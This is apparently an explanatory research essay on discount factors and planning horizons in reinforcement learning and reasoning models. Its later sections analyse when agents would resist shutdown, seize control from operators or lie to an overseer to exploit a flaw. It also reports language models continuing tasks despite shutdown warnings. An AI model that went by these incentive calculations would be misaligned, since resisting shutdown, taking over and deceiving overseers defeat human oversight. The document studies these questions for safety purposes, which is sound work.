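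Searching deeper is an inefficient way for a patient agent to reduce the effect of errors in its terminal value estimate. Searching k steps ahead multiplies any such error by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes 69 more steps to halve the effect. With two actions per step, that makes the search tree about 6 × 10²⁰ times as large. Halving the error in the estimate achieves the same reduction with no extra search. Real estimates are more accurate in some states than in others, so a few more steps of search can help more than this suggests, but most of a patient agent's foresight has to come from what it has learned.

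*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) applies the idea to the discount factor. It starts with a heuristic h(s), a rough guess of each state's long-term value. The agent learns with a discount factor of λγ in place of γ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and receives an extra (1−λ)γh(s′) for arriving in state s′. Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the guess, but it still makes the best long-term choices if the guess is exact. Setting h to zero everywhere leaves only the lowered guidance factor.

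Their example is a row of ten cells in which, at γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to move right. They set λ to 0.5, which gives a discount factor of 0.45 and an effective horizon of less than two steps. Without a heuristic, the agent learned a short-sighted policy. With the average return from moving at random as the heuristic, it learned the best policy at the same discount factor. It did not learn the best policy when the heuristic came from the short-sighted policy's own values. Someone who saw only the 0.45 in the program could not tell how far ahead the results guiding the agent's choices are. Human approval can also supply the missing foresight, if the overseer rates actions by their expected long-term results.

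### How much search ordinary tasks need

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know why reinforcement learning often succeeds when the worst case is so bad. They analysed a simple procedure for tasks with no randomness. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random play to the end of the episode, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average result. Over a task of T steps, this uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience. Writing m as a power of A turns the total into

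T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The bound on the experience needed grows exponentially with H instead of the task's full length, T, so a task is much easier than the worst case suggests when H is far below T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, H is at most 10.2. The bound is then about 180 million steps of experience, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

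H can be small even when rewards come late. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. H is still small, because the random runs reach the end and show which early actions led to higher totals. An older measure ignores rewards beyond the searched steps, so by that measure this task is as hard as the worst case. But if only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never finds it, and H is close to T.

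The researchers ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each of their 155 environments. PPO found the best policy in 95 and DQN in 117. The bound based on H ranked the environments by difficulty much better than the worst-case bound did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.24 for PPO and 0.74 against 0.15 for DQN. Its estimates were still typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. It also predicted how much learning would speed up when the researchers added intermediate rewards that reduce the need for search but leave the best policy and the distance to the goal unchanged.

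These results cover games and grid worlds with a fixed set of actions and no randomness. The researchers also shortened some episodes to keep the number of states manageable. The results do not show that H is small for tasks such as running a company.

### Shorter chains of learning steps

Long tasks are also hard for agents that learn values without searching. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would solve the problem on four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

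The researchers made the tasks easy in every respect except length. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings covered the situations they would meet. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved results on some tasks, but not enough to master them. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same source, so poor data was unlikely to explain the failures.

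Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to temporal-difference learning, because an error in the next state's value becomes part of the target for the current one, and so on back to the start. They isolated the effect in a task they call combination-lock, which has a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end.

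They compared ordinary one-step learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. This multi-step return has the same form as a short search with a terminal value, except that the steps come from recorded experience. In a lock with 4,096 states, the multi-step return shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. If every link added an error of 0.01, the value of the first state would be off by about 41 with one-step learning and by 0.64 with 64-step learning.

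As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Its estimates agreed with one another about as well as the other's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. An engineer who checked only whether neighbouring estimates were consistent would have missed the problem. Larger networks and slower learning rates made little difference.

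In the robot tasks, multi-step returns raised the success rate on many of the tasks, and often raised the level at which it stopped improving with more data. A hierarchical policy helped on others. One part of the policy chooses a nearby subgoal and another moves towards it, so neither has to learn the whole route from a distant goal to the next movement. With eight cubes, imitating the recorded actions succeeded in some attempts with this division and in none without it. Only a method that combined both changes made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them. Multi-step returns depend on the recorded behaviour being close to optimal over short stretches.

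Horizon reduction, as Park and colleagues use the term, shortens the chain of learning steps but leaves the goal as distant as before. In the lock task, γ was 1 for both learners, so a reward 4,096 steps away counted in full and the best policy was the same for both. The shorter chain made the agent better at reaching the far end. Developers who use such methods for efficiency are therefore also making their agents able to pursue more distant goals.

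Distant goals cause another difficulty even when there are no values to learn. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained agents to imitate recorded actions, labelling each action with a state reached later in the recording, as if that state had been the goal. All agents then took the same test, in which a perfect planner gave them only nearby subgoals. Agents trained with distant goals were much worse at reaching these subgoals. The drop was smaller for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

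Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about the next action. Three cubes can be placed in up to six orders, so the final arrangement hardly indicates which cube to pick up first. They prove that the information a future state carries about the present action cannot increase with distance. As a result, the network learns in training to rely on its current surroundings and make little use of the goal it is given.

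As a remedy, they improved an agent trained on distant goals by having it learn from one trained on nearby goals. The student copied both the teacher's actions and how those actions varied with small changes in the surroundings. Compared with copying the actions alone, this raised the success rate from 4% to 30% in a three-cube task and from 40% to 57% in a two-cube task.

### Discounting in the training of reasoning models

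A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this reward by γ once for every token of reasoning. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.74 after 300. At γ = 1, both receive 1, so the reward does not favor shorter reasoning.

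If γ is too low, training can favour shorter reasoning over more accurate reasoning. Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 300 tokens and be right 95% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the expected discounted rewards are 0.737 and 0.704, so training favours the shorter, less accurate approach. At γ = 0.9999, they are 0.882 and 0.922, so it favours the longer, more accurate one. The two approaches have equal expected rewards at a γ of about 0.9995.

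A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it stays optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful answers on average. If p is the chance of success and L the average length of a successful answer, then for γ close to 1 the expected reward is approximately

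p − (1−γ) × p × (L−1)

As γ approaches 1, the second term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in p, so length matters only when comparing equally accurate policies. The proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem.

The researchers trained four models with and without discounting and tested them on mathematics problems.

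| Model | Test | Mean length in tokens | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218 → 170 | −22% | 91.1% → 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 125 → 109 | −13% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 491 → 385 | −22% | 64.8% → 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 328 → 258 | −22% | 24.5% → 24.8% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% | 14.0% → 19.3% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 1,060 → 708 | −33% | 36.9% → 35.7% |
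| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 891 → 700 | −22% | 10.0% → 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 798 → 684 | −14% | 35.1% → 34.8% |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter across all the tests, including two that the table leaves out, and accuracy mostly changed little. The larger gains in accuracy came on contest papers with only a few dozen problems, where a handful of answers can change the score by several points. Accuracy held up partly because, for each model, the researchers chose γ from the settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, taking the one with the shortest answers. On a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

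The comparison models were trained with GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, with γ = 1. Companies seldom publish the discount factors used to train their leading models, so it is hard to know how common this choice is. When γ is 1, the optimisation horizon is the whole episode, which these experiments capped at an answer length of between 786 and 4,096 tokens.

Discounting of this kind is equivalent to a small penalty for each token of reasoning, regardless of when the results of an answer occur in the world. A correct recommendation that takes ten years to produce benefits receives the same reward as one that produces them today, if the reasoning is equally long. The discount saves computation by encouraging a model to finish reasoning sooner, but it does not limit how far into the future the model can consider consequences.

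### Accurate prediction and long plans

Experiments with learned world models in 2026 suggest that better models and faster computers lengthen the plans an agent can carry out less steadily than they would if model error and the computation needed for search were the only obstacles. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports the clearest reversal, in a comparison of three versions of a model called LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated space of two rooms joined by a door. In the table, an error of 1 means that the model's predictions are no better than assuming that nothing moves.

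| One-step error | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goals 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The least accurate model did best by far with distant goals, but the comparison is weak evidence about the cause because it covers only three models, each trained once. That model also based its predictions on one past image, while the others used three, which might explain the difference.

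Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, provide a better-controlled test. They repeated training three times and measured planning at successive stages. The first round of training improved one-step prediction by 32% and planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen stages, prediction improved by a further 15%, but it had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.01).

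Terminal values are part of the explanation. The TwoRoom planner predicts 25 steps ahead, so a goal 25 steps away is at the end of its search, while one 100 steps away is far beyond it. For the distant goals, the planner has to score its last predicted state by the distance between the model's internal descriptions of that state and the goal, which can be a poor guide to how many steps remain. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test on 16 robot tasks with the real simulator in place of the learned model, so that every prediction was perfect. Even then, the planner got useful guidance only if the goal was near the last predicted state.

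Distance can be misleading when there are walls, since a spot just across a wall can look near but take many steps to reach. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Success on the Wall task rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. But the evidence on walls is mixed. In the TwoRoom study, one version of the model reached 79% of goals in the starting room and 40% of equally distant goals in the other room. A more accurate version reached 15% and 21%, which was not a reliable difference.

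Prediction errors also compound when a model chains many predictions together. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a model to predict over variable lengths of time, so that it needs fewer predictions to look far ahead. The success rate for TwoRoom goals 100 steps away rose from 36% to 68%, although the higher figure comes from choosing the best of three planners for each setting. A long plan needs predictions that stay accurate over many steps and a good estimate of the final state's value, and one-step accuracy doesn't guarantee either.

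A more accurate model does not automatically help an agent reach more distant goals, and that ability can also improve while the model stays the same. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* attributes the performance gap between near and distant goals in one TwoRoom model to the planner's objective, and concludes that closing the gap required no change to the model. A developer who monitored only the model's prediction error would have no warning of such an improvement.

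## Why impatience should weaken the motive to resist shutdown

An agent earns nothing after its operators switch it off, so an agent that cares about future reward can have a reason to stop them. Impatience weakens that reason. The argument has three premises:

1. Resisting shutdown costs the agent something at the time, such as work it could have done instead.
2. The benefit comes later, as reward that shutdown would have prevented.
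3. The agent discounts later reward.

If γ is low enough, the discounted benefit is smaller than the cost, and the agent does better by leaving the off-switch alone.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, and its operators plan to shut it down in 20 steps. It can prevent this by giving up 5 points now. It would then keep earning 1 point per step from step 20 onward, which is worth γ²⁰/(1−γ) today, where γ is its discount factor. This is 81.8 points at γ = 0.99, 7.2 at 0.95 and 1.2 at 0.9, so only the agent with γ = 0.9 would accept shutdown. An agent with a hard cutoff, which ignores all reward from step 20 onward, would accept shutdown no matter how large that reward was. But if the agent with γ = 0.9 could earn 5 points per step after step 20, it would value them at 6.1 points today and would resist.

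Any of the premises can fail. The agent may give up nothing by resisting, or it may benefit immediately. It might not discount its own goals, even if engineers trained it with a low γ.

### What a patient agent will pay

Thornley (2024) made the link between patience and resistance precise in *The Shutdown Problem*. That problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice at an early step to influence whether it shuts down at a later one.

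Thornley measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, the utility of that step, and assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available (Option Set Independence).
- It is indifferent between two histories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference).
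- Given any two options, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent, so there are no pairs it cannot rank (Completeness).
- If it likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third (Transitivity).

Suppose an agent earns some utility at an early step of a history and some at a later one. The agent is patient about this history, in Thornley's sense, if it would give up an amount e early to gain k times e later, and would turn down an extra e early if taking it meant losing l times e later. If the agent discounts exponentially by a factor γ per step, k and l must each exceed 1/γᵈ, where d is the number of steps between the two. Over ten steps, that threshold is about 1.1 at γ = 0.99 and 1,024 at γ = 0.5.

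Another history is identical to this one until the later step, when the agent shuts down. If the agent prefers to continue, it likes giving up e early for the larger later utility even more. By Transitivity, it would therefore give up e early to avoid shutdown and collect the larger amount. If the agent prefers to shut down, the same reasoning in reverse shows that it would pass up an extra e early to shut down instead of continuing with less. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. Completeness rules out any other case, so a patient agent will give up something early to avoid shutdown, to cause it, or both. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for a given later gain.

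Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. It prefers 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1, and it regards shutting down at step 2 as no better or worse than finding nothing at step 2 and shutting down afterwards. The agent would therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2 and find 101 facts then. It need not be very patient to do this. With exponential discounting, any γ above 0.495 is enough, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about two steps. At a lower γ, the agent would give up fewer facts to prevent shutdown, but it would still give up 40 at γ = 0.4 and 10 at γ = 0.1.

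The amount an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown falls to zero only at γ = 0. Thornley expects such an agent to be nearly useless, because a step lasts only as long as one action, and an agent that looked no further would seem to people to be flailing. This assumes that the utility of a step includes only what the agent achieves during that step, not an overseer's rating of its long-term results.

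Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, for instance by giving less reward for facts discovered later. However, any impatience makes an agent less useful, and an agent that is at all patient will still give up some reward to influence the button. This tradeoff arises because discounting affects resistance in the same way as any other investment. The agent with γ = 0.9 that would not give up 5 points to disable its off-switch would also not give up 5 points for an ordinary repair that brings in 1 point per step from step 20 onward. The approach therefore depends on whether people can ensure that interfering with the button requires giving up more reward than a usefully patient agent would accept.

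Developers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough on its own. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it saw in training, and a capable agent has many others, such as misleading arguments, a decoy button or help from other agents. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain from interfering. Patience makes both problems worse, since a patient agent will put more effort into finding a new method and give more weight to a large later gain. An imperfect aversion is therefore more likely to hold in an agent that is also impatient.

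### When taking over beats complying

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an agent must be before it gains by seizing control. The agent earns 1 point for every step in which it operates. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p at each step, after which it earns nothing. At the start, the agent can confront them, which means permanently removing their ability to shut it down. If it does, it takes a one-time penalty of C points and earns no reward during that step, then earns 1 point per step forever.

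An agent that complies is still running after t steps with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so complying is worth

1 + γ(1−p) + γ²(1−p)² + … = 1/(1−γ(1−p))

and confronting is worth

−C + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ) − C

If confrontation is free (C = 0), the two are equal when (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution below 1 is

γ* = (1−√p)/(1−p)

which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, γ* is about 0.91. An agent with a higher γ confronts, and one with a lower γ complies. Since p cannot exceed 1, the threshold never falls below 0.5.

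The corresponding effective horizon is 1 + 1/√p, or 11 steps when p is 1%. At that rate, shutdown comes after 100 steps on average. An agent can therefore gain by removing a threat that will probably come long after its effective horizon, because it might come sooner.

If confrontation reduces the agent's reward by C, the agent still chooses it when C is below γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. The limit rises steeply with γ, as the table shows for p = 0.01.

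| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of complying | Value of free confrontation | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 9.00 | none |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.81 | 19.00 | 2.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 99.00 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 999.00 | 908.01 |

Complying is worth at most 100 points, however patient the agent is, because shutdown comes after 100 steps on average. The value of confronting grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no fixed cost deters a sufficiently patient agent. Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one with an enormous C, since C includes the agent's own aversion to harming or disobeying people. An aversion worth 3 points would restrain the agent with γ = 0.95, but the agent with γ = 0.999 would need one worth more than 900.

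Impatience deters an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting makes it lose reward. The threshold of 0.91 depends on how much reward the agent loses while it confronts people. At γ = 0.9, removing the risk of shutdown is worth 0.83 points, less than the 1 point lost. If the agent could confront people and do its normal work in the same step, confrontation would increase its discounted reward at any γ above zero.

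The result also depends on Saklakov's assumption that confrontation always succeeds. An attempt that might fail is worth less, so the threshold depends on how capable the agent is. Saklakov also assumes that the agent gets the same reward per step before and after it takes control. If control doubled its reward, the threshold for free confrontation at p = 0.01 would fall from 0.91 to about 0.50. An agent that relied on people for part of its reward would have a higher threshold.

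In the model, the chance of shutdown stays the same whatever the agent does, and the agent decides once whether to confront immediately or never. Allowing it to confront later would not change the result while the losses and risks from confrontation stay constant, because an agent that gains by confronting gains most by doing it at once. In practice, an agent could comply until it had a chance to confront with smaller losses. An impatient agent has little reason to prepare for such a chance, but it may still take one that arises.

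Saklakov also considers operators who know the agent's incentives. If the agent would lose nothing by confronting them, the operators do better to shut it down first, so peaceful cooperation is unstable. Both sides can do best by leaving each other alone if confrontation would leave the agent worse off. An agent impatient enough to lose by confrontation would meet this condition even if it cared nothing for people, as long as the operators could tell how impatient it was.

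### Discounting in theorems about power

Saklakov's agent has a particular goal, to collect a constant reward for as long as possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what is best for most goals. They define the power of a state roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could collect from that state onward, taken over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent destinations has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

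The test of whether an action is best for "most" reward functions is to take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffled versions favour each action. Some of the results hold at every discount factor, but these need a symmetry that few environments have: the futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of those open after the other.

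Their broader results, including the one about shutdown, concern an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). Such an agent ends up wherever it can earn the most reward per step forever. Shutdown is only one of many places it could stay, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Because power changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to show that their results about optimal actions also extend to values near 1.

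Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay permanently in any one of them. The rewards of all the states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best choice if its reward is greater than (1−γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the best room's. The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9, so shutdown is best for a fraction 0.5 − 0.4γ of reward functions. That is about 10% at γ = 0.99, 30% at γ = 0.5 and 50% at γ = 0.

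Impatience thus removes the general tendency to avoid shutdown in this example, but half of all reward functions still favour avoiding it because the corridor has a higher reward than shutdown. The result also depends on the rooms being two steps away. If the agent could enter them directly, shutdown would be best for only 10% of reward functions at every γ, including zero, because even a short-sighted agent benefits from having many options within reach.

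Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied this kind of counting to agents that have learned a goal in training. They assume that many goals fit the agent's training behaviour and that it learns one of these at random. The agent then faces an entirely new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives it the shutdown state's reward once, while it can visit some of the other states repeatedly.

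γ determines which of those other states matter. One of them counts if the agent's future visits to it, each discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. In that case, any goal that favours shutdown becomes one that doesn't when the two states swap rewards. If n states count, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training make it best to avoid shutdown.

A state that the agent can reach in d steps and then stay in has a discounted visit count of γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ). A state two steps away adds to the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown if γ is above 0.5, and a state ten steps away does so if γ is above about 0.82. Suppose there is one such state at each distance from one to ten steps. At γ = 0.6 only the nearest two contribute, and the guaranteed share is 67%. At γ = 0.83 all ten contribute, and the share rises to 91%. Even with γ close to zero, the state one step away still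 contributes, which guarantees a share of one half. Krakovna and Kramar list a high discount factor among their simplifying assumptions.

### Whether there is a motive to weaken

These results matter for safety only if capable agents would otherwise have a substantial motive to resist shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in two papers from June 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines whether it is difficult to design competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. One of its targets is Thornley's First Theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

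Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it may prefer dropping it to disobeying. A shutdown request could change an artificial agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that people have seen a danger, so the agent may expect worse results from carrying on. And an agent with some respect for human wishes will regard defying the request as bad in itself.

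Both effects fit into the argument from delay, because the evidence reduces the later benefit of resisting and respect for human wishes adds to the immediate loss. A more patient agent needs more of this respect to comply. In the opening example, preventing shutdown meant losing 5 points for a later benefit worth 7.2 to the agent with γ = 0.95. That agent would comply if it regarded defying a request as a further loss of at least 2.2 points. The agent with γ = 0.99 would need to regard it as a further loss of about 77 points.

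Defenders of the original argument can reply that a request is evidence of danger only to an agent that shares people's idea of what is dangerous. An agent that wants nothing except facts would learn only that people object to what it is doing. Turner (2022) argues similarly in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a highly intelligent AI might know what people wanted and still not do it. Thorstad accepts that an agent largely unconcerned with human preferences might resist, but says that the assumption that AI agents would be this unconcerned needs its own defence. The difficulty of making agents do exactly what people want is not enough to support it, because an agent can be imperfectly obedient without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

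Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar. Modern AI systems likewise learn general concepts, such as theft, that guide them in new situations. If so, the share n/(n+1) is not the probability that a real agent will avoid shutdown. γ still matters, because a high γ increases the number of later opportunities that could outweigh shutdown for an agent with a given goal. Thorstad does grant that current training may give agents too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

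In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about power. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

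On this view, the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports little beyond the weakest claim. By shuffling an agent's rewards, we learn what other conceivable agents would do, but little about an agent whose training gave it particular values. Thorstad shows that counting states can give odd results by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown resistance, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

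Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random, but warned that it may be hard to find ones that avoid harmful power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more general defence of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He finds some truth in it, but also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

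Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes and need not discount anything. An agent that wants a company's accounts to be correct at the end of the year may care just as much about that result when it is months away. Impatience cannot weaken the motives of an agent with this kind of goal.

The experimental evidence also leaves room for dispute. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how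 to allow the shutdown. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour. If the models did have a motive to continue, it was to reach the next problem, which was only a few steps away, so a low discount factor would have done little to weaken it.

If the motive to resist shutdown is weaker than many researchers fear, the drawbacks of measures against it may outweigh their benefits. Thorstad makes this criticism of an alternative to impatience that drops Thornley's Completeness condition. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would neither seek nor avoid an early end. In their simulated grids, the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many more coins the long one offers. But within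 a game of a given length, it will invest early for a later return, which an impatient agent fails to do.

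## What it means for an AI to be short-sighted

Most safety proposals for short-sighted agents use a hard cutoff rather than a discount factor. One sets no time limit and instead has the agent ignore its effects on other agents.

### Four kinds of time limit

A time limit is a rule for how much weight the agent gives today to reward at a later step.

- Smooth discounting is ordinary exponential discounting with a factor γ.
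- A fixed end date gives full weight to rewards before that date and none to rewards after it.
- A moving window gives full weight to rewards in the next H steps and none to later ones. It moves forward with the agent, so a reward that lies outside it today will be inside it later.
- Concern for the present step only is the same as γ = 0, or a window one step long.

An agent that discounts smoothly can still act for the sake of a distant reward if the reward is large enough. At γ = 0.9, 1,000 points 50 steps away are worth 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5 points now, so the agent would give up 4 points now to get them. With a hard cutoff at 49 steps or fewer, they would be worth nothing. A reward ten times as large has the same present value about 22 steps further away, so a designer who relies on γ has to know the largest possible reward.

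Suppose an agent checks a company's payment software once a day and finds a flaw. An automatic scoring system gives the agent 1 point today for an accurate report. If the agent instead tells its overseer the software is sound, it doesn't get that point, but the flaw stays in place, and 30 days later the agent can exploit it for 100 points.

| Time limit | Value today of 100 points in 30 days | What the agent does |
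|---|---|---|
| Smooth, γ = 0.9 | 4.2 | lies |
| Smooth, γ = 0.8 | 0.12 | reports the flaw |
| End date in 60 days | 100 | lies |
| End date in 14 days | 0 | reports the flaw |
| Moving window of 14 days | 0 | reports the flaw |
| Present step only | 0 | reports the flaw |

The agent with γ = 0.8 would lie for a prize of more than about 808 points. The two agents with a 14-day limit would not lie for any prize 30 days away, but both would lie if they could exploit the flaw in 10 days. Once the agent with a fixed end date has only nine days left, it would no longer gain from a 10-day scheme, whereas the agent with a moving window always has another 14 days ahead of it.

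No time limit prevents an agent from lying if the lie is rewarded immediately. If the scoring system gave 2 points for a favourable report and 1 for an accurate one, every agent in the table would lie. A hard cutoff also removes concern for harm that comes after it, so an agent whose cutoff is in 14 days has no reason of its own to avoid damage that will appear in the third week.

### Consistency over time

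In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chooses the best plan today will still follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. The answer depends on whether they weight a future pleasure by its date or by how far away it is. If someone values champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, that reason is as good in March as in August. But if they discount the champagne because it is far away, its weight rises as the day approaches. Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance in time, plans stay stable only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

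Hyperbolic discounting breaks this rule. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + κd, where d is the delay and κ (kappa) sets how steeply a person discounts. With κ = 0.2 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is worth $91.67, so the person takes the $100. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times, taking the $110 if their daily γ is above 0.909 and the $100 if it is lower.

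*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended the result to agents whose weights change with age in any way. An agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, at each later time, its weights for the remaining steps are its original weights multiplied by a common factor. Exponential discounting meets this condition because each step multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γ. A fixed end date also meets it, since the weights never change. For this reason, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime. A moving window does not meet the condition, because a reward just outside the window has a weight of 0 today and 1 tomorrow, and no multiple of 0 is 1.

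Inconsistency can have very bad results. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can collect a single reward that grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It never collects anything, although at every step it intends to collect at the next one. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 3/4 at the third step, where the discounted value is highest.

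Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window, but they seldom procrastinate like this. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that an agent whose weights are almost consistent loses little, so cutting off an exponential discount far enough ahead does little harm. If no reward exceeds 1, then at γ = 0.9 the discounted rewards from step 100 onward add up to at most 0.0003 points. But a prize of a million points 100 steps away would be worth 27 points today, so a cutoff that hardly affects ordinary performance could still remove the motive for a plan with very high stakes.

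### What the agent would change in its successors

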